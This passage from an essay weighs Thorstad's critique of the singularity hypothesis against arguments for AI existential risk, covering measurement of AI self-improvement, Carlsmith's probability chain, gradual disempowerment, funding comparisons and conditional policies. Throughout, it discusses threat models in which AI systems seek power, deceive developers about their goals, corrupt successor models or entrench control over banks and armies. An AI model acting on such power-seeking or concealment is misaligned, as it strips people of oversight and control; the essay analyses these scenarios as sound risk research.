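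These findings don't meet Thorstad's burden of proof, because nobody has shown that AI is making progress accelerate. But they are only weak evidence for his view. Defenders such as Davidson and Houlden predict an explosion after AI has taken over AI research, and at Anthropic people still supervise or share all of that work. We should therefore expect much the same figures in 2026 whether they or Thorstad are right. The figures would be more informative if AI led nearly all of the research and the pace still didn't change.

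### Why more data can't settle the long run

Even perfect data on the next few years would not prove that an explosion was under way, because the outcome also depends on returns at capability levels no system has reached. Returns could be weak at first and strong later, or the reverse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore treats accelerating returns over a measured range as only limited evidence for an explosion, and slowing returns as limited evidence against one. The evidence is stronger if we also know how the returns have been changing.

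Measurement error adds to the difficulty, because a tiny difference in returns can determine whether growth explodes or slows down. In Ord's equation, growth accelerates if the exponent *p* is above 1. If AI efficiency is now tripling every year, then after a tenfold rise it would be growing 3.4-fold a year with a *p* of 1.05 and 2.7-fold a year with a *p* of 0.95. Researchers would have to distinguish these rates, but their estimates of the present rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

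Better measurement of efficiency would therefore do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning exactly how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. A more precise growth rate for METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, would make almost no difference on its own.

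AI companies already have much of the missing information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also suggests a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. Such a trial would avoid relying on staff to judge their own productivity. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the companies' figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to its systems and data comparable to that of its employees.

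A slowdown in the supply of chips, which shortages of electricity or capital could cause, would be a more direct test of self-improvement. At present, the trend in AI progress would look the same whether it came from AI's own contribution or from growing numbers of chips and researchers. If those numbers grew more slowly and progress kept its pace, AI's contribution would be the most likely reason. If progress slowed in step with them, the recent gains would have depended on growing inputs, as sceptics suspect.

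## Whether the case for concern about AI depends on a singularity

Thorstad treats the singularity hypothesis as the first premise of the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. His objection weakens arguments that start from this premise, but several newer arguments for the same danger start from different premises.

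### The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument

Thorstad attributes the classic argument to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI. It has four premises:

1. Self-improving AI will quickly become superintelligent.
2. Because this happens so quickly, one project will gain a decisive advantage over all others, and its AI will become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world.
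3. A superintelligent system could have almost any goal, including goals that leave no room for human welfare. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever its goal, such a system would probably seek power, because power helps to achieve most goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

The conclusion is that humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe unless people take strong corrective measures.

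Only the first two premises depend on fast growth. If one project is six months ahead of its closest rival and both improve at the same rate, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. The argument also depends on the total growth being large, since Bostrom assumes his singleton has "cognitive superpowers" that let it overcome any human opposition.

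The third and fourth premises could be true of a system that improved slowly or not at all. But without the first two, they imply only that some AI systems might seek power, which doesn't show that any could take it.

Thorstad has since attacked the fourth premise as well, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which examines mathematical results that people have used to support the premise, such as those Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple illustration of these results, an agent must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to three, and it will stay for good in whichever room it enters. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite, the second door is the better choice in three cases out of four. Keeping options open therefore serves most goals, but an agent that prefers to do so need not want to take over its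 surroundings. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the argument requires.

### Arguments without fast growth

Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, summarises a detailed argument he published in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each step concerns the period up to 2070, and he gives it a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true.

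| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
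| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, he raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent a year later. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls 5 percent a minimum and thinks the true figure is much higher. A general worry about such estimates is that a long chain of steps can have a low overall probability even when each step seems likely. For example, six steps at 80 percent each give only 26 percent.

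None of Carlsmith's steps requires AI to improve itself, though fast growth would make the fifth step more probable. If slow growth halved that step's probability to 20 percent, the overall probability would fall from 5.1 to 2.6 percent, which is still a serious risk.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a different route to catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. AI might contribute to many smaller harms at once, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Each could make the others harder to repair, until a shock that society would once have survived caused an irreversible collapse. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, but only if the harms build up faster than people can repair them, and many societies have recovered from severe damage.

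In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described what they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI could do these things better or more cheaply, competition would push companies and states to replace people. Voting and consumer choice would also lose influence as people's share of economic activity shrank. People's loss of influence in one area would then reduce their influence in others, because whoever controlled the automated economy could use its wealth to shape politics and culture. People might eventually be unable to regain control even if they all wanted to.

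The table compares what the four arguments require.

| Argument | Very fast growth | One dominant system | AI that seeks power | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | yes | yes | yes | far above human |
| Carlsmith | no | no | yes | above the best humans at some important tasks |
| Kasirzadeh | no | no | no | enough to cause widespread harm |
| Kulveit and colleagues | no | no | no | enough to replace most human work |

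Thorstad's objection to fast growth directly affects only the first row, and his criticism of instrumental convergence affects the first two. He commends the effort to argue for concern about AI without relying on a singularity, but thinks such arguments must overcome three difficulties that Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoid.

### Time for rivals and for reaction

Slower growth gives other projects time to compete for power and people time to learn about AI and respond. Thorstad points out that Bostrom himself accepts this. Slower growth therefore makes it harder to argue that a single AI system would come to rule the world.

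The newer arguments for concern about AI don't require a single system to take control. In Carlsmith's argument, many systems could each gain some of the power that people lose. Kulveit and his colleagues see competition as part of the danger, because a company that insists that people make its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. More rivals would then speed up the loss of human control.

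Extra time also helps only if people can use it to make AI safe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could survive extremely powerful AI by aligning it with human values, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human goals. If they are right, slow growth could postpone a catastrophe without preventing it.

Growth can also be far too slow for a singularity and still leave people little time to respond, for example if automated research makes AI progress three times as fast while safety research and lawmaking keep their old pace. This is the main reason to take seriously Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim that the weak version of the singularity hypothesis, which drops the strong growth assumptions, is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one.

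| Interval | Progress at the old pace | Progress at triple the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Four months between two versions of a model | 4 months' worth | 1 year's worth |
| A six-month lead over a rival | 6 months' worth | 18 months' worth |
| Two years to draft and pass a law | 2 years' worth | 6 years' worth |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives similar reasons to think that recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. He expects it to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and a wider gap between the leader and its rivals would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. A single AI system with harmful goals could also deliberately corrupt all its successors. This last danger requires only that AI systems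 do enough of the work of building other AI systems, even if progress doesn't accelerate.

These are good reasons to worry about modest acceleration, but they don't make it equivalent to an explosion. If progress tripled for one year and then returned to its old pace, the leader's extra advantage would stop growing, and lawmakers could begin to catch up. AI might also speed up safety research. Modest acceleration is therefore nearly as worrying as an explosion if the main danger is that a company releases a system it doesn't understand, but less worrying if the main danger is that one system takes over before anyone can respond.

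Thorstad has not answered this point in detail. He objects that the weak version is a different claim. In the interview for Into AI Safety, he also recalls that when he wrote his paper, some people already thought other arguments for concern about AI were improving and had better supporting data. That supports his view that the singularity hypothesis was losing favour, but it also means that refuting the hypothesis would not answer everyone who worries about AI.

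### Whether weaker systems could cause a catastrophe

Thorstad puts more weight on the second difficulty. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's cognitive superpowers with more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. A system with these powers might cause a financial crisis or misfire a missile, but an existential catastrophe is far worse. Thorstad cites a growing view that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill all of humanity would probably fall far short.

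Thorstad is right to press this point. Carlsmith's fourth step requires a trillion dollars of damage, about 1 percent of a year's world output, and his fifth requires that nearly everyone permanently lose power. Carlsmith thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the first would lead to the second, but Thorstad notes that Carlsmith doesn't argue extensively for this figure. If the chance were 1 percent instead, the total risk would be about 0.1 percent.

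The comparison with nuclear weapons fits less well when the feared outcome is a loss of control instead of extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild because the exploded weapons could not resist them, whereas AI systems that had taken over banks, factories or armies could go on defending their position. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a loss of control in which people hand over power themselves and nobody has to be killed.

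Large numbers of AI systems might also make up for a lack of superintelligence. According to an estimate discussed earlier, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reached their level. A million capable people who never slept and shared a goal would be a major power, even if none of them was a genius. But the AI systems would depend on electricity, chips and buildings that people could at first shut off.

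Recent progress has somewhat reduced this difficulty. When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, AI systems could do little sustained work on their own. By 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This makes it more plausible that AI could carry out long computer operations, including some that Carlsmith had in mind, but it is only indirect evidence about whether AI could win political influence, run an army or keep power permanently.

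Permanence remains the hardest part to establish. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that people who had lost their economic and political influence would lack the means to get it back. But people would lose that influence gradually, and would have many chances to stop the loss before it became irreversible. To overcome Thorstad's objection, defenders of the argument would have to explain why people would miss all of those chances.

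### Whether to act now

Finally, Thorstad argues that threats further in the future are less urgent. Safety methods designed for today's AI might not work on later kinds, just as methods for older expert systems, which followed written rules of logic, might be useless for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money. If all goes well, they will have fewer other problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on.

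This would be persuasive if dangerous AI were a century away, but denying the singularity hypothesis doesn't put it that far off, and Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach the human level. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that are somewhat better than people at important tasks, and the argument by Kulveit and his colleagues requires AI that can replace most workers. Either kind of AI could be developed soon without an intelligence explosion.

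*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey which suggests that the timing of very advanced AI depends little on an explosion. Researchers estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within a given time of first reaching the human level. The median answer was 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for thirty. Many of them doubted a sudden leap but thought machines would probably be far ahead within a generation. These estimates are only opinions, and they predate much of the recent progress, but they weigh against leaving the matter to later generations.

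The worry that present safety work will become obsolete also depends on how AI develops. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that developers will keep using today's methods for the foreseeable future, and that capabilities will rise without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort also rise smoothly. If these assumptions hold, researchers can test safety methods on present systems and adapt them as the systems improve, which makes early work more useful. A sudden breakthrough in a basement, a possibility Bostrom raised, would be much more likely to make that work irrelevant.

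The same plan allows for the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. If research effort rises tenfold in a year, capabilities could rise very quickly without any single large jump.

Developments up to 2026 have weakened the case for waiting more than they have strengthened the case that AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic's figures indicate that people already use AI for much of the work of building AI, so how far to trust it in that role is now a practical question. Some other threats may still be distant, and Thorstad's argument for postponement applies more strongly to them.

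### Acting on a low credence

Thorstad's burden of proof concerns how much to believe, but what to do also depends on the stakes, the downsides of acting and whether we can reverse a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of fire in a theatre should still want fire exits, even though they should not believe that it will burn down.

The cost of acting can be high, though. Thorstad says in the Into AI Safety interview that charities can save a life for about 5,000 dollars. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimates that AI safety received about 180 million dollars in 2024, which could have saved about 36,000 lives at that rate.

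Whether the spending could do as much good depends on several uncertain numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an intelligence explosion would have a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. Suppose also that a year's spending on AI safety reduces that chance by a thousandth of its size, from 10 to 9.99 percent. The expected number of lives saved is then

credence in an explosion × 10% × 0.1% × 8 billion

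The last column of the table adds the assumptions that there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone if there is no explosion, and that the same spending also reduces this risk by a thousandth.

| Credence in an explosion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per life with the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | $225,000 | $2,230 |
| 1% | 8,000 | $22,500 | $2,060 |
| 10% | 80,000 | $2,250 | $1,180 |

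If the danger comes only from an explosion, Thorstad's objection is decisive at the two lower credences, because the money would do more good preventing malaria. The two uses of the money break even at a credence of 4.5 percent. In the last column, AI safety is the better use at all three credences, and the possibility of an explosion hardly affects the result. A donor who assigns even a 1 percent chance to catastrophe by another route can therefore accept everything Thorstad says about growth and still support AI safety.

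The least certain number in this example is the effect of the spending. Nobody knows whether 180 million dollars reduces the risk by a thousandth, a millionth or nothing, and badly chosen research could increase it. If the money were a tenth as effective, all the costs would be ten times as high, and malaria nets would be more cost-effective in the last column too. Thorstad's worry that present safety methods will become irrelevant is a claim about this number. A defender of AI safety spending has to answer it with evidence about what the work achieves, because showing that the danger is large isn't enough.

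Reversibility doesn't clearly favour either side. Human extinction and a child's death from malaria are both irreversible. Donors can redirect next year's money, so they need not settle the question permanently. Thorstad considers a choice that is harder to reverse, faced by optimists who hope that machines will one day revive them in digital form. Brain scanning and cryonic freezing are fatal to a living person, so someone who expected a singularity soon might choose to die now in the hope of being restored, and a low credence in the hypothesis is a strong reason against doing so.

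### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The example included only people who are now alive. Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority, also count everyone who might live later. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad explains that if there could be 10^40 people in the future, then even a 10^−20 chance of bringing that future about is worth 10^20 lives in expectation, more than any charity can save today.

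With stakes this large, Thorstad's objection to fast growth would barely matter. Lowering someone's credence from 10 percent to 0.1 percent divides the expected benefit by 100, but 10^20 divided by 100 is 10^18, still far more than 36,000. A stranger could use the same reasoning to take your wallet by promising a reward large enough to outweigh your disbelief. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and they use the term "fanaticism" for the general willingness to trade a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a much greater one.

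Many people would like to reject fanaticism, but Thorstad says he isn't sure where he stands, because the alternatives have problems too. One alternative is to limit how much value anything can have. But if a world of 10 billion people is already half as good as a world can be, then adding 10^297 more people is worth no more than the first 10 billion were. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, but that requires deciding which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

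The spending example illustrates this second problem. At a credence of 0.1 percent in an explosion, a year's spending on AI safety has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one donor's gift of 5,000 dollars has a chance of about 1 in 360 billion. Under a rule that ignores chances below one in a billion, each donor should give nothing, even though the combined gifts of 36,000 donors would pass the threshold. Judging the programme as a whole is more reasonable. A credence of 0.1 percent isn't small enough to ignore, but no one should fund a programme merely because so many lives are at stake that no doubt could outweigh them.

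Thorstad also disputes how much is at stake. *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) summarises Thorstad's argument that longtermists greatly overestimate how many people will live in the future, partly because preventing one extinction still leaves humanity exposed to later extinction risks.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise the average to five, and the gain would be one century at any constant level of risk. Longtermists who claim an enormous gain therefore need to show that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell ten-thousandfold after this century, to 0.002 percent per century, removing the present risk would add 10,000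 centuries.

In the most popular account of why risk would fall so sharply, AI becomes so capable that it protects humanity from every later danger. Thorstad replies that anyone who attributes such powers to AI has to explain where they come from, and he argues that the explanation relies on a singularity after all.

This is a strong point against people who say they don't need the singularity hypothesis but rely on an almost endless future. It applies more to how capable AI becomes than to how quickly it gets there. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries instead of one, because AI took that long to provide reliable protection, removing this century's risk would still add about 1,300 centuries. Changes other than superhuman AI might also reduce the risk, although it is hard to see what would reduce it by a factor of 10,000.

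The case for concern about AI thus depends on a singularity much more when the concern is for the distant future than when it is for people alive today. Mathers observes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has put nearly all its effort into AI, partly for longtermist reasons, and complains that longtermists have mostly left Thorstad's criticisms unanswered. But Mathers allows that AI safety work might be worth its cost just for the present lives it could save.

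### Philanthropy

Thorstad's main practical conclusion is that donors should spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease. In the Into AI Safety interview, he says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, have moved hundreds of millions and perhaps billions of dollars a year away from such causes. He suggests asking where the money goes. A malaria charity sends wealth from rich countries to poor ones, while a grant to a Californian laboratory adds to the wealth of a region that already has a lot of it. He also complains that the phrase "AI safety" has come to mean existential risk, which makes it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as the military use of AI. (He is open about having accepted grants from the same donors he criticises.)

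Haimes compares funding for AI safety with other spending. Open Philanthropy gave about 136 million dollars to AI safety in 2024 and roughly twice as much to global health and wellbeing. Private investment in AI that year was 150 billion dollars, more than 800 times the total for AI safety. This doesn't answer Thorstad, because a donor choosing between two charities can't spend the investors' money. But it does suggest asking AI companies to pay for more of the safety work, which would leave donors with more money for other causes.

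Donors who accept Thorstad's arguments about growth should therefore change what they fund within AI safety, not just how much. Research on controlling a system that becomes superintelligent within days loses most of its value, far more than research on concentrated power, misuse, or AI systems that hide their goals from their developers. Some of the latter research would be useful even if AI never advanced far beyond its present level.

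### Rules that apply only if growth takes off

Companies that automated most work might earn extraordinary profits, while their former employees earned little or nothing. A windfall clause commits a company in advance to share any profits above a very high level. Thorstad thinks that if the singularity hypothesis is true, such clauses are among the most important policy issues of our time and deserve "herculean efforts" today. If growth is slower, he thinks they are still important, but less urgent and less valuable.

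He may underestimate how well such clauses suit people with low credence. A company that never makes enormous profits never has to pay, so the clause itself is almost free if the singularity hypothesis is false. The same goes for any rule that takes effect only when growth becomes very fast. Let *p* be the credence in an explosion, *B* the benefit of the rule if one happens, *C* its cost in that case, and *F* the cost of setting it up now. The rule is worth having if

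*p* × (*B* − *C*) > *F*

If *B* exceeds *C* by a trillion dollars, setting up the rule is worth up to 1 billion dollars at a credence of 0.1 percent, 10 billion at 1 percent and 100 billion at 10 percent. Low credence therefore justifies avoiding enormous efforts, but not opposing a rule that costs little to write. Rules are also easier to agree on before anyone knows which company will have to pay.

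The restrictions that Ord lists in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* differ in what society would lose if no explosion were possible. A limit on how much AI capability may rise in a month would not slow development as long as progress stayed below the limit, and an enforced pause at a specified level of capability would not slow it until a system reached that level. Both could still go wrong if regulators set the level too low or measured capability badly. A ban on some kinds of self-improvement would deprive society of the ordinary benefits of that research whether or not an explosion was possible. People who disagree about the singularity hypothesis should therefore find it easier to agree on the first two.

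Ord also proposes that leading companies report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes. This would require even less effort, because the companies already know roughly how long they take to train a new model and put it to work on the next one. It would be evidence for Thorstad's view if the rounds stopped getting shorter, whereas rounds that kept getting shorter with no drop in the gain from each would be an early warning of an explosion. Even without an explosion, regulators could use the figures to decide how often to test new models, since a yearly inspection would miss most of them if companies produced one every month.
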